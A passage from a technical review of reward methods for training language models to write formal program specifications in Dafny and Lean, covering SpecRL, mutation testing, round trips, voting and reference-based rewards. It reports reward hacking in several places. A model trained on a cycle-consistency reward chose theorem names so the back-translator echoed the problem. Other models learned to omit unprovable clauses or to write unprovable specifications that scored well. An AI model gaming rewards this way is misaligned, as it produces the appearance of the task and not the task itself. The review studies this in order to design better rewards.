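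Even so, SpecRL beat both baselines on verification and completeness at every model size, and its relative gain in completeness on a single attempt grew from 13.5% for the smallest model to 33.9% for the largest. On a second test set of 107 programs from the benchmark DafnyBench, reinforcement learning raised the share of programs that the 7-billion-parameter model verified with eight attempts from 33.64% to 40.19%, and raised its completeness from 20.44% to 24.17%. On the contest programs, its completeness (27.00%) was slightly higher than that of GPT-5.1 (26.33%), a much larger OpenAI model from 2025, but GPT-5.1 verified more programs (22.84%). All of these programs were public, so they may have been in any of the models' training data.

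A reward for stricter specifications also helped programs verify, even though stricter specifications are harder to prove. Huang and colleagues attribute this to method calls, where one weak specification can block the proof of every caller that depends on it.

The researchers also removed parts of the reward when training the 1.5-billion-parameter model. With the full reward and a single attempt, 4.42% of candidates verified and completeness was 22.24%. Without the altered pairs, completeness was 19.11% and fewer candidates verified. Without the verification reward, completeness rose to 29.42%, but the share that verified fell below that of the starting model (1.72%). The model had learned to write specifications that excluded altered pairs but that Dafny could not prove.

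Specifications that don't verify evidently count towards completeness, as this last result shows, and a specification that forbids correct behaviour along with wrong behaviour can score very well. Completeness is therefore informative only alongside the verification rate, and both rose with SpecRL. The result without altered pairs is milder than the arithmetic in the previous section would suggest, since training on verification alone did not make this model's specifications weaker than at the start, when completeness was 17.80%.

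Another reason for caution is that the same procedure produced the altered pairs for training and testing, so a model could have learned which kinds of wrong output the procedure tends to generate. The last column of the table is a partial check, because SpecRL's reward never used the reference specifications. On that measure, the number of programs rose from 15 to 21.

A graded score can teach more than an all-or-nothing one, as the method `findItem` shows. It returns whether a list contains an item with a given name. The reference specification says what must hold if the answer is "true" but leaves "false" unconstrained, so it forbids only 2 of 8 altered pairs. The model trained with the reference-based reward added that the answer must be "true" if the first item matches. This made its specification stricter than the reference, which earned the full reward, but the specification still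 forbids only 5 of the 8 pairs. SpecRL's model wrote a specification that covers every position in the list and forbids all 8.

### Where the correct outputs come from

SpecRL is fairly cheap. Preparing 58,256 altered pairs for 5,002 programs cost about $250 in language-model fees, and training all four models took about 3,160 GPU-hours. The cost is low because SpecRL gets its "correct" outputs by running the code, which also means that its score measures fit to $P$ instead of $I$.

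The buggy `Max` described earlier stops one element early and returns 4 for [3,1,4,1,5]. SpecRL would record 4 as the real output, and a language model might well propose 5 as an altered one. SpecRL would then reward a specification for ruling out 5, the correct answer. A faithful specification would do worse, because the buggy code cannot satisfy it and it would fail verification. This does not matter when documenting a trusted program, but when a specification is written from a request, the outputs have to come from a source other than the code.

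People can supply them, for instance by approving proposed test cases, but this takes time. Another option is to run several programs written for the same task and keep the outputs they agree on. *Correct Tests Are Not Enough* (2026) uses this method to grade tests that a model wrote from a problem description. It counts an input as valid only if a set of audited reference programs all run successfully on it and agree. According to the paper, their agreement does not prove that the input obeys every constraint in the description. For example, if a problem guarantees a non-empty list, several programs might all return 0 for an empty one, and a test that requires 0 would be stricter than the problem.

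Some tests do not need exact outputs. A *metamorphic relation* links the results of several runs. For example, reordering an array should not change its maximum. According to *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a survey of tests written by language models, such relations help when the exact output is hard to predict, but establishing where a relation is valid is a separate task from generating it. The reordering relation is right for `Max` but would be wrong for a method that returns the position of the largest element, since reordering can change that position.

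SpecRL scores specifications by running them, which also limits it to those that can be executed. The filter for executable checks removed 17% of the candidate training programs that had reached that stage. As an alternative, Huang and colleagues tried symbolic checking of the kind Lahiri uses. It took eight times as long on average across ten programs, and 14 times as long on the contest programs among them. Scoring already takes up nearly half of each training step's time, so they kept to executable specifications.

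### Altering the program instead of the output

Software testers have long used deliberate errors in another way, called *mutation testing*. A tool makes a small change to a program, producing a *mutant*, and checks whether any test fails. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) uses the specification in place of the tests. If a mutant of `Max` returns `m + 1`, the repaired specification would reject it, or "kill" it, but the weak specification still accepts it because `m + 1` is also at least as large as every element. When a mutant "survives" like this, it suggests that the specification is too weak.

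MutDafny has 40 operators, each of which makes one kind of change to a program. Thirty of them, such as replacing `<` with `<=` or deleting a statement, come from tools for other languages. The other ten reverse bug fixes found by reading 1,475 changes to public Dafny projects that looked like bug fixes. The operators produced 118,458 mutants from 794 Dafny programs. The average specification killed 82% of the mutants on which the verifier reached a verdict, and 30,459 mutants survived in total.

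A surviving mutant is only a hint, because some changes make no difference. `Max` updates its running maximum when `a[i] >= m`. If a mutation changes this to `a[i] > m`, the method no longer replaces the maximum with an equal number, but it returns the same result for every array. No specification that fits the original program can kill this *equivalent mutant*. Amaral and colleagues inspected the 284 survivors in the specified methods of 24 randomly chosen files, which took one person eight hours:

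- 157 were equivalent to the original program.
- 77 pointed to real weaknesses, which came from just five specifications.
- For the remaining 50 they could not reach a conclusion.

One of the five was the specification for common elements that Lahiri's measure had already exposed. Two similar specifications, for common elements and for removing the elements of one array from another, also permitted an empty list. The fourth, for the sum of the divisors that two numbers share, permitted sums that leave out some of those divisors. The last, for inserting a value into a search tree, required the result to be a valid search tree but didn't require it to contain the new value, so a method that returned the old tree unchanged would pass.

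A high count of killed mutants can also reflect a fragile proof instead of a strict specification. Dafny may reject a mutant that still behaves correctly, because the change can break the proof, for example by invalidating an invariant. In *DSpec2Test*, Pinto, Faria and colleagues (2026) used MutDafny to produce 170 mutants that all failed verification. By running tests and inspecting the mutants that passed them, they found that 17 behaved exactly like the original.

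Equivalent mutants might harm a reward less than their number suggests. Such a mutant should survive under every specification that fits the code, so it would lower the scores of all verified attempts by about the same amount, and the group-relative method would cancel most of this loss. An altered output that happens to be valid is more harmful, because the faithful specification loses credit for accepting it while the too-strict one loses nothing. The greater obstacle to training with mutated programs is time. MutDafny needed 22 minutes per program on average, since Dafny has to process and verify every mutant, while SpecRL's runtime checks took about one second per program in its authors' small comparison. Amaral and colleagues offer MutDafny to developers and have not used it to train a model.

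Some evidence suggests that mutation scores agree with human judgement. *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (2025) uses them to rate the completeness of specifications that language models wrote for Java programs. It reports that a check against human labels for 20 specifications confirmed that the measure is reliable.

Both methods also depend on the choice of errors. Lahiri wrote in 2026 that altered outputs should reflect the mistakes that people and AI systems actually make, and counted this among the harder parts of measuring completeness. MutDafny's results support him, since 31% of the mutants from the ten operators based on real bug fixes survived, compared with 24% of the mutants from the 30 standard operators. A specification can therefore look better than it is if the tests use only simple errors. Even operators based on bug fixes make small, local changes. *Improving Debugging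 in Verification-Aware Languages Through Automated Fault Localization* (2026), which evaluates its method on such mutants, cautions that real bugs might involve complex logic errors or subtly wrong specifications.

### Tests that the verifier checks against the specification

Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, detect weak specifications without altering anything. They write each test as a small method that calls the program and asserts the expected result. Dafny ignores a method's code when it checks a caller, so it can prove the assertion only if the specification implies it. A test asserting that `Max` returns 5 for [3,1,4,1,5] would fail under the weak specification even though the code returns 5, because that specification also permits 100.

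Lahiri had considered a check of this kind in 2024 but decided against it, arguing that it gives no credit for a good but imprecise specification and requires a single output where several may be valid. Faria and colleagues address the second problem by writing tests that allow any of the valid outputs. If a program searches for 4 in [1,4,4,6], the test asserts that the answer is position 1 or position 2. To catch specifications that are too strict, they add negative tests, which Dafny must *fail* to prove. One asserts that the answer is position 1. If Dafny can prove that, the specification has ruled out position 2, which is also valid.

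They tried this on 110 small Dafny programs, averaging 23 lines of code. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, received the code, a plain-language description and the positive tests, and had to write the specifications, invariants and other hints. After each failure, they tried again using the verifier's error messages. Within eight attempts, the models produced annotations that passed both the verifier and the tests for 98.2% of the programs.

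The authors then compared all 110 specifications with expert-written ones and judged 106 of them logically equivalent. This comparison matters because the models could see the tests, so a model could have passed by writing a specification that merely listed the expected results. The models evidently did not do this.

The four specifications that differed from the experts' versions were all too strict in the sense used here. One required a search to return the first match when the description allowed any match. The other three left out a precondition, such as that an array must not be empty, and so required particular behaviour in cases the description excluded. Positive tests can't catch these errors, because a specification that is too strict may still imply every expected result. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four once negative tests were added.

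Weak specifications were rare in this experiment. Faria and colleagues examined 165 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5, excluding syntax errors and timeouts, and found only 7 in which the code verified but the tests exposed a weak or missing postcondition. Proofs caused more trouble. In a statistical model of which programs succeeded, each additional proof hint in the expert solution lowered the odds of success by about 44%, compared with about 5% for each additional line of annotation. For short programs with a clear description, capable models may not need much training in writing specifications. The experiment does not show how much a weaker model would learn from such tests, because the researchers used them to select and repair answers and did not train a model.

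Any finite set of tests leaves gaps, and the choice of inputs matters as much as the choice of wrong outputs. DSpec2Test, a tool that Pinto and colleagues describe, derives tests from a specification instead of using tests to check one. Such tests inherit any mistakes in the specification, so they can't show that it is faithful, but one of the tool's failures shows why inputs matter. For a method that finds the last occurrence of a number in a sorted list, the solver chose a list with one element. The first and last occurrences were therefore the same, and a buggy program passed the test. Searching for 5 in [5,5,6] would have distinguished the two occurrences.

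The planned fix is to require, for each relevant clause of the specification, an input for which some wrong output violates only that clause. The same rule would be useful for choosing the altered pairs in a reward, since a model gets no reward for adding a clause that no pair tests. SpecRL's pairs for `Max` already follow it. The output 100 violates only the clause about membership, 3 violates only the clause about size, and 99 violates only the clause about empty arrays.

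## Agreement between independent translations as a substitute reward

Tests need a source of correct outputs. When a model has only a description, there may be no code to run and nobody to write the tests. Developers can instead have a model formalize the same text twice and check whether the two versions mean the same thing, which doesn't require a correct answer. This method depends on there being many ways to get a specification wrong and, apart from wording, only one way to get it right, so two wrong versions should rarely match.

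Two numbers determine how much agreement proves. Let $p$ be the probability that a single translation is faithful, and $e$ the probability that two unfaithful translations are equivalent because they contain the same mistake. If the success of one translation doesn't affect the success of the other, then

$$\Pr(\text{faithful} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2\, e}$$

Suppose a task is hard enough that a single translation is right with probability $p = 0.2$, but mistakes vary so much that two wrong translations agree with probability only $e = 0.02$. A pair that agrees is then right about 76% of the time. If $e$ is 0.25 instead, that figure drops to 20%, the same as for a single translation, so agreement adds no information. In general, agreement counts in favour of a translation only if $e$ is smaller than $p/(1-p)$. This threshold falls as tasks get harder, so the method depends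 more on mistakes being different.

### The round trip

In a round trip, a model translates a text into a formal statement. A model that doesn't see the original text then translates the statement back into ordinary language. A program can compare the new text with the original, or a model can formalize the new text and a solver can compare the two formal statements.

Suppose the request is "return the largest element of the array" and the model writes the weak specification for `Max`. An accurate back-translation would be "return a number at least as large as every element". Comparing this with the request could reveal that the specification doesn't require the number to be in the array.

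Shebzukhov (2026), in *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning*, a student project at Stanford, used a comparison of texts as a training reward. It relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If $u$ is the embedding of the original problem and $v$ that of the back-translation, the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

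$$r = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and is close to 0 for unrelated texts. The reward is graded, and computing it doesn't require running Lean.

Shebzukhov first trained Qwen3.5-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, on about 75,000 pairs of problems and Lean statements. A second model was trained to translate Lean statements back into problems and then kept fixed. During reinforcement learning, the first model wrote eight Lean statements for each of about 7,700 problems, and the group-relative method compared their round-trip scores. The mean score rose from 0.513 to 0.669 on 700 unseen problems from the same collection, and from 0.422 to 0.561 on 660 problems from PutnamBench.

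These gains don't show that the Lean statements became more faithful. The same fixed back-translator produced both the reward and the final scores, and Shebzukhov did not test whether the statements were equivalent to PutnamBench's human-written ones. The only measure based on reference statements was the model's error in predicting them word by word, which rose slightly, from 0.680 to 0.691.

In one published example, the score rose from 0.590 to 0.988 after reinforcement learning, although the model's formal claim stayed the same. The problem asks for a proof that $1 - a/b - c/d > 1/1983^3$ for positive integers with $a + c \le 1982$ and $a/b + c/d < 1$. Only the names had changed, with the theorem renamed from `qwen` to `positive_integers_a_b_c_d`. These names don't affect what a theorem claims in Lean, but they affected the back-translator, which returned Lean code for the first version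 and English for the second.

The formal claim is also wrong. Its variables are declared as natural numbers, and Lean rounds down when dividing those. This turns $1/1983^3$ into 0, and the condition $a/b + c/d < 1$ then forces both fractions to be 0, leaving only $1 > 0$ to prove. The back-translator wrote `a / b` as an ordinary fraction, which restored the meaning lost in the formal statement, so the comparison gave an almost perfect match.

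The reward doesn't require a formal statement. A 9-billion-parameter model that had only supervised training answered the same problem with a page of mathematical reasoning in English and scored 0.738, more than the smaller model's Lean statement had scored before reinforcement learning. For another problem, the smaller model named its theorem `prove_for_every_nonnegative_integer_k`, and the back-translator reproduced the original problem word for word, for a score of 1.000. Shebzukhov calls such echoes reward hacking and proposes adding Lean's compiler to the reward. The compiler would reject the English reasoning, and hiding theorem names from the back-translator would remove the hints they give, but neither measure would expose the error about division.

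### Round trips checked by a solver

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) compares formal statements instead of texts. It uses 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas law. A language model, either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, formalized each rule, translated the result back into English and formalized that translation, with no memory between steps. Both formal versions used a fixed vocabulary, such as a predicate for whether a vehicle is on a given roadway at a given time. The solver Z3 then checked whether the two versions were equivalent by looking for a situation in which one is true and the other false.

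When the versions differed, a model read all four texts, identified the first step that had changed the meaning, and explained the problem. The system then redid that step and the ones after it, up to three times. For comparison, the researchers also restarted from the original rule. The table shows the share of rules for which the two formal versions ended up equivalent.

| Rules | Model | No repair | Start again | Repair the diagnosed step |
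|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 64.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 84.7% | 82.7% |
| Hunting and fishing | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 81.8% | 85.7% |
| Hunting and fishing | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 85.5% | 78.9% |

GPT-5.2 did worse with targeted repair because it nearly always attributed the failure to the first step. When Claude diagnosed the failures and GPT-5.2 did everything else, the shares rose to 90.7% and 94.7%.

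Amrollahi and colleagues tested in two ways whether equivalence correlates with faithfulness. First, they used a small language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another to compare each rule with its back-translation. After repair, the model labeled the two texts contradictory or unrelated 1.45 to 2.52 times as often for rules that had failed the solver's check as for rules that had passed. Second, one of the researchers read 25 of Claude's formalizations without knowing the solver's verdicts. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful, as were 8 of the 11 that had failed. The other four each had one detail wrong.

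In this small sample, a pass suggested that the formalization was faithful, but most failures were false alarms. A faithful formalization fails if a later step distorts it, and Claude placed the first error in the original formalization in only 25% of its traffic diagnoses and 32% of the other diagnoses. If the verdict were used as a reward, the model would often lose credit because of errors in later steps.

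Repair also raised agreement much more than it improved the comparison of texts. Over the four rows of the table, the number of rules that passed rose from 258 to 378 out of 453. The number that the small language model flagged fell only from 86 to 80, partly because repairing the last step changes neither of the texts the model compares. Such a repair also leaves the original formalization unchanged, although that is the one a user would keep.

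The solver's check has a more basic gap. Its comparison is exact but covers only the two formal statements, not the original text. In the `Max` example, the weak specification becomes "return a number at least as large as every element", and an accurate formalization of that sentence is the weak specification again. The solver correctly reports that the two are equivalent, but both lack the condition that the result must be in the array. The embedding method does compare its result with the original text, though crudely. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that an omission repeated in both formalizations passes the solver's check. They suggest that future systems add a comparison of the texts to the repair loop.

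### Voting and shared mistakes

Voting avoids this gap because the model works from the original text each time. It writes many specifications for the same task, a solver groups the equivalent ones, and the largest group is chosen. A condition missing from one attempt may be present in the others.

This fails when the most common answer is wrong. Dai and colleagues give the example of problem 135 from HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems. The problem asks for the largest position at which an element is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. For [6,0,1,2,3], counting from 0, the answer is 1.

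The language model Qwen3.6-Flash wrote 30 specifications for this task. The largest group contained 8, all of which required the result to be either −1 or the last position at which the numbers fall. This is too weak, because it permits −1 for every array. Only 5 of the 30 were correct, permitting −1 only if the numbers never fall. Voting therefore picks a wrong specification, which would accept a buggy program that searches backwards from the end of the array, stops just before checking position 1, and returns −1 for [6,0,1,2,3].

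Consider two attempts drawn independently at these rates. Both contain the common mistake with probability $(8/30)^2 \approx 7.1\%$, and both are correct with probability $(5/30)^2 \approx 2.8\%$. Even ignoring every other wrong answer on which they might agree, the chance that an agreeing pair is correct is at most

$$\frac{5^2}{5^2 + 8^2} = \frac{25}{89} \approx 28\%$$

That is better than the 17% for a single attempt, but a matching pair is still more likely to be wrong than right. Taking more samples makes the vote worse. With 3,000 attempts at the same rates, about 800 would contain the common mistake and about 500 would be correct, so the mistake would almost certainly win the vote. The same mistake recurs, even though no attempt influences another, because every attempt comes from the same model reading the same text, and that model is prone to it.

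### Contrapuntal languages

Dai and colleagues try to make shared mistakes rarer by changing the notation in which the model writes. They call their pairs of notations contrapuntal languages, after counterpoint, in which independent melodies fit together. The procedure builds a new pair for each task:

1. The model writes draft specifications in a standard logical notation until it has ten valid ones.
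2. A program cuts each draft into fragments. The fragments become the building blocks of a new language, and a block may have gaps for other blocks. The program does this twice, with different cuts, to make two languages.
3. A solver chooses the cuts so that both languages can express every draft, but no draft has the same structure in both.
4. The model formalizes the original task ten times in each language.
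5. The solver compares the results across the two languages. The system accepts a specification only if the solver proves it equivalent to one written in the other language.

The draft "if p then q" might be a chain of two blocks in one language, "if p then …" and "q", and a tree of three blocks in the other, "if … then …", "p" and "q". Renaming the blocks can't turn the chain into the tree, so the model can't reuse the structure of its first answer when it writes the second.

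The method depends on how the two languages differ. For problem 135, the researchers also split the drafts at random and built one language from each half. The first language led to no correct specifications and the second to seven, so no correct pair could match. The common mistake appeared in both, and the system accepted it. With contrapuntal languages, both sets of blocks included the parts needed to restrict when −1 is allowed, and the system accepted the correct specification. Across the whole evaluation, the share of accepted specifications that were correct was 15% lower, in relative terms, with random splitting.

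The evaluation used 161 tasks from HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval, and 175 harder contest problems from LiveCodeBench. A specification counted as correct if it permitted the right output on every test and caught every buggy program in a set prepared for the task. The sets contained 779 buggy programs for HumanEval+ and 2,587 for LiveCodeBench, including 1,618 wrong answers that contestants had submitted. Each method could use 30 model responses per task. The table averages results over GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-Flash, the latter with and without its thinking mode. It counts a specification as incorrect if the solver left any correct-output test undecided.

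| Method | HumanEval+: accepted specifications that are correct | HumanEval+: tasks with an accepted specification | LiveCodeBench: accepted specifications that are correct | LiveCodeBench: tasks with an accepted specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 31.7% | – | 18.7% | – |
| Round trip with solver | 49.3% | 64.6% | 28.2% | 52.0% |
| Voting | 52.4% | 73.3% | 42.7% | 48.8% |
| Contrapuntal languages | 60.3% | 29.8% | 56.6% | 8.8% |

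All three checks therefore select better specifications than taking every valid attempt. Dai and colleagues report that their method beat the best other method for each model by a relative 12.0% on HumanEval+ and 42.9% on LiveCodeBench, averaged over the three settings. Much of the LiveCodeBench gain comes from GPT-5.4 mini, for which the share of correct specifications rose from 26.4% to 50.4%. Even with contrapuntal languages, about four in ten accepted specifications were not correct by this standard.

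The figures for catching bugs look better, but they include only specifications that permitted all the correct outputs. The accepted specifications rejected 98.6% of the buggy programs on HumanEval+, against 92.8% for the best alternative, and 96.2% on LiveCodeBench, against 78.3%. These figures also count each buggy program separately, whereas in the table a specification counts as incorrect if it misses even one.

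The drawback is that contrapuntal languages accept no specifications for about 70% of HumanEval+ tasks and 91% of LiveCodeBench tasks. Multiplying the share of tasks covered by the average share of correct specifications within a task gives a rough count of successes. Out of 100 HumanEval+ tasks, voting accepts specifications for about 73 and is right on about 24, while contrapuntal languages accept them for about 30 and are right on about 15. Out of 100 LiveCodeBench tasks, voting is right on about 10 of the 49 it accepts, and contrapuntal languages are right on about 4 of 9.

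Contrapuntal languages produce fewer correct specifications, but far fewer wrong ones. Dai and colleagues consider this worthwhile for verification, since a wrong specification can let a bug through, whereas a rejected task only remains unresolved. Many tasks were also too hard for the models, whose first drafts included a correct specification for only 39.2% of HumanEval+ tasks and 13.0% of LiveCodeBench tasks. If the check were used as a reward, a model would therefore learn nothing from most tasks.

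Some rejections have causes other than a bad specification. Dai and colleagues classified 216 failures of their system. In 38.9% of them, the system accepted an incorrect specification, usually when none of the drafts was correct. In the other 61.1%, it failed to accept a specification, sometimes because the model made syntax errors in the unfamiliar notation and sometimes because the solver ran out of time before determining whether two specifications were equivalent.

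They also measured how often mistakes coincide, the $e$ in the formula at the start of this section. Among pairs of wrong specifications on HumanEval+, 25.2% were equivalent when the model wrote both in standard notation and 21.9% when it used the two new languages. On LiveCodeBench the rate fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. For a task with $p = 0.2$, these changes would raise the probability that an agreeing pair is right from 20% to 22% with the HumanEval+ rates and from 38% to 52% with the LiveCodeBench rates. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, so these figures are only illustrations, but they show how much the remaining shared mistakes affect the reliability of agreement. The translations are still not fully independent, because both languages come from the same drafts and the same model reads the same description each time.

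Sometimes translations disagree because the description is ambiguous. HumanEval's problem 154 asks whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word, but doesn't say what to do if the word to be rotated is empty. For this case, 8 of 10 specifications in one contrapuntal language required the answer "false", while all 10 in the other required "true", which is also the benchmark's answer. The assumption that there is only one right specification is false here. A vote would hide the ambiguity, and a reward for agreement would push the model towards one of the readings, when the useful response is to ask the user.

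### Agreement between agents that write Dafny

A program and its specification can also serve as the two translations. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) tested this on the numerical entry requirements of 96 clinical trials. One language model, the Specifier, read the requirements and listed their limits. These limits, such as a minimum age, became a Dafny predicate. Another model, the Implementer, read the same text and wrote a method that decides whether a patient is eligible. The Implementer received the names and types of the predicate's variables, but not the limits. Dafny checked whether the method and the predicate give the same answer for every possible patient.

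In an earlier version, both models had received the same list of limits, already extracted from the text. Dafny verified 50 of 52 documents at the first attempt, but the models had had no opportunity to disagree. When each model read the text for itself, agreement was much lower:

| Specifier | Implementer | Agree | One model missed a limit | Contradict each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 59.3% | 14.3% | 26.4% |
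| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini | 53.0% | 27.7% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | 14.3% | 61.5% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4% | 22.9% | 42.7% |

Two more runs gave similar averages. In one contradiction, the first model required an age of at least 18 and the second an age below 18. In another, the models differed only on whether a patient aged exactly 18 qualifies.

The newest pair of models agreed less often than GPT-4.1-mini did with itself. This doesn't show that the newer models are less accurate, because the study has no reference answers and two copies of one model may agree by making the same mistakes. Maji also told the Specifier to read the text literally and the Implementer to infer what the trial's designers intended, so swapping the models' roles also swapped their instructions. The experiment can't separate these effects.

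Some agreements meant very little. For one document, the Implementer found no limits in the text and wrote a method that just called the Specifier's predicate. Dafny verified the method because any predicate is equivalent to itself. For another document, the agreed specification was impossible to satisfy, so it would have excluded every patient.

Agreement also fell as specifications grew. When GPT-4.1-mini filled both roles, it agreed with itself on 78.6% of documents with one to three limits, 52.8% of those with four to seven, and 15.4% (2 of 13) of those with eight or more. We would expect roughly this decline if the two translations had to match on each limit separately. If each limit matched with probability 0.89, all limits would match 79% of the time for documents with two limits, about 53% for those with five or six, and only 31% for those with ten. A reward that requires full agreement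 would therefore be rare for long specifications, even mostly correct ones.

### From filter to reward

Among these methods, only Shebzukhov's comparison of embeddings served as a training reward. Amrollahi and colleagues used agreement to flag and repair formalizations, Dai and colleagues used it to accept or reject them, and Maji used it only as a measurement. A method that works well as a filter may not work well as a reward, because filtering doesn't change the model, while training on a reward makes the model produce more of whatever scores well.

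Suppose the 30 specifications for problem 135 formed a training group, and each one in the largest set of agreeing specifications earned 1 while the rest earned 0. The mean reward would be 0.267 and the standard deviation 0.442. The group-relative method would give each of the 8 specifications with the common mistake an advantage of about +1.66, and each of the 5 correct ones about −0.60. Training would make the mistake even more common and increase its lead in the next vote.

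When the correct specification for a task is already the most common, the same reward would reinforce it, even without a reference answer. The overall effect depends on how often the most common specification is correct. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, an average of 10% to 43% of the specifications that voting accepted for a task were correct, depending on the model and benchmark. For these models and tasks, a reward based on voting would have reinforced wrong specifications more often than correct ones. A more capable model or easier tasks could reverse this.

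A reward for agreement also favours leaving things out. If a model writes `ensures true` every time, its attempts all agree, and a solver will find the specifications at the two ends of a round trip equivalent. A model that omits the hard conditions has fewer chances to contradict itself, as the drop in agreement on longer clinical-trial specifications suggests. The altered outputs in SpecRL's reward would counteract this, because a specification that omits conditions rules out fewer of them.

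Developers could also keep one translator fixed, so that the two can't converge on the same empty answer. Shebzukhov kept the back-translator fixed, but the trained model learned to choose theorem names that made the back-translator produce better English. The incentive to game the comparison is weaker if one side of it comes from outside the models, such as a test checked by a person or a specification written by an expert.

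## Reference specifications and model judges as a substitute reward

If an expert has written a reference specification for a training task, a developer can use a solver to compare the model's specification with it on every input at once, and reward the model if the two match. If there is no reference, the developer can use a second model to judge whether the specification means the same as the text it came from. Both rewards depend on judgements people made earlier, when they wrote the references or labelled the examples used to train and test the judge.

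### The subset reward

Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, trained models to add specifications to existing Dafny code. A candidate earned rewards for compiling and for verifying, and a further *subset reward* if it was at least as strong as a reference specification. Dafny checks this by trying to prove two implications:

$$\text{Pre}_{\text{ref}} \Rightarrow \text{Pre}_{\text{gen}}$$

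$$\text{Pre}_{\text{ref}} \Rightarrow (\text{Post}_{\text{gen}} \Rightarrow \text{Post}_{\text{ref}})$$

If the first holds, the candidate covers every input that the reference covers. If the second holds, the reference permits every output that the candidate permits on those inputs.

If the weak `Max` specification is the reference and the repaired one is the candidate, the candidate earns the reward because both implications hold. The repaired version has no precondition, so the first implication becomes "if the array is non-empty, then true", which holds. The second holds because the repaired postcondition includes the weak one as a clause. If the roles are reversed, the first implication fails on the empty array, and the second fails on [3,1,4,1,5] with the output 100.

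In terms of sets, a candidate that passes both checks and also verifies satisfies

$$P \subseteq S_{\text{gen}} \subseteq S_{\text{ref}}$$

Verifying the candidate against the code is essential, because a postcondition of `false` implies any reference. Every candidate that verifies and implies the reference earns the same reward. If the reference is weak, weak specifications can therefore earn full reward, as happened when a model wrote a `findItem` specification that covered only the first item of the list.

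Reference specifications are slow to write by hand. Yan and colleagues cite an estimate that specifying 50 entry-level programs can take two computer scientists about 220 hours. At that rate, the 4,500 programs in their reinforcement learning would have taken nearly 20,000 hours. They instead used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which translated most of the programs from Python, wrote the specifications, and had up to ten rounds to repair whatever Dafny rejected. Nobody reviewed the results beyond spot checks, so the process guarantees only that each reference is true of its code.

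The models have 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They were first trained to imitate 3,000 examples and then trained with reinforcement learning, making four attempts per program. The table gives results for one attempt at each of 512 unseen programs.

| Model size | Training | Verifies | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | Supervised only | 33.6% | 18.0% |
| 0.5 billion | Verification reward | 92.8% | 20.7% |
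| 0.5 billion | With subset reward | 65.8% | 30.1% |
| 14 billion | Supervised only | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| 14 billion | Verification reward | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| 14 billion | With subset reward | 85.9% | 55.3% |

Dividing the last column by the one before it gives the share of verified specifications that were as strong as the reference. For the largest model, this share fell from 54% to 40% when training rewarded only verification, because the model learned to leave out clauses it couldn't prove. With the subset reward, it rose to 64%.

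The gains were smaller on harder programs. On 300 longer programs assembled from contest problems, the largest model's specifications were as strong as the reference for 7.7% of programs after reinforcement learning, up from 4.7%. That is an increase from about 14 programs to 23, which Yan and colleagues report as a relative gain of 63.8%.

In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, a similar reward also helped less on contest programs than SpecRL's altered outputs, which need no references.

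### Going beyond the reference

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on a reference, but argue that a model can surpass the reference. For about 8% of programs, at least one of the trained model's 128 attempts contained a postcondition that ruled out more than all the postconditions from the supervised model's 128 attempts combined.

In one example from Yan and colleagues, a program looks for a princess, marked "p", in a square grid. Claude's reference specification assumes that the grid contains one. The trained model dropped this assumption and specified that the result (−1, −1) means there is no princess. Yan and colleagues call the new specification strictly stronger. As printed, however, it permits the result (−1, 3), which the reference forbids, because one of its clauses applies only when both coordinates are −1 and the other only when neither is. They insert the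 comparison of the two specifications into the program before running Dafny, so the verifier may have used facts about the code that exclude such a result.

They also suggest that the reference need not stay fixed, since specifications can be ordered by strength and a model can refine them step by step. Existing code limits this process, because a specification that forbids something the code does will fail verification. A specification written from a request, before any code exists, has no such limit and could become strict enough to forbid behaviour that the user wanted.

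A reference can also settle a question that the request left open. Suppose the task is to find the position of the largest element, and the reference requires the first such position. A specification that allows either 0 or 2 for [5,1,5] is weaker than the reference and earns no subset reward, even if the user would accept both answers. Similarly, if the reference for "remove duplicates" keeps one copy of each number, a model that correctly formalizes the other reading earns no reward.

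### Equivalence to a reference theorem

A theorem has no code to rule out a formal statement that is too strong, so researchers usually require the formal statement and a reference statement to imply each other. *StepFun-Formalizer* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used equivalence to a human-written statement as the reward for translating problems into Lean.

In one of their examples, a customer wants at least 550 donuts, which are sold only by the dozen at $7.49 a dozen. The problem is to prove that the lowest possible price is $344.54. The correct translation considers $n$ dozens with $12n \ge 550$. An earlier model, Kimina-Autoformalizer, instead let $n$ be the number of donuts, required it to be a multiple of 12, and priced each donut at $7.49. The lowest price is then $4,134.48, so the formal claim is false and can't be equivalent to a correct reference.

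To reduce the computation needed for the check, Wu and colleagues let Lean try only one search tactic in each direction, and they required the proof of each statement to use the other. A faithful translation in an unusual form can fail this test. Their 32-billion-parameter model matched the reference on its first attempt for 40.5% of problems on the benchmark FormalMATH-Lite and 26.7% on ProverBench, the best results among the systems they compared. Those scores also reflect supervised training on about 183,000 translated problems, so they don't isolate the reward's contribution.

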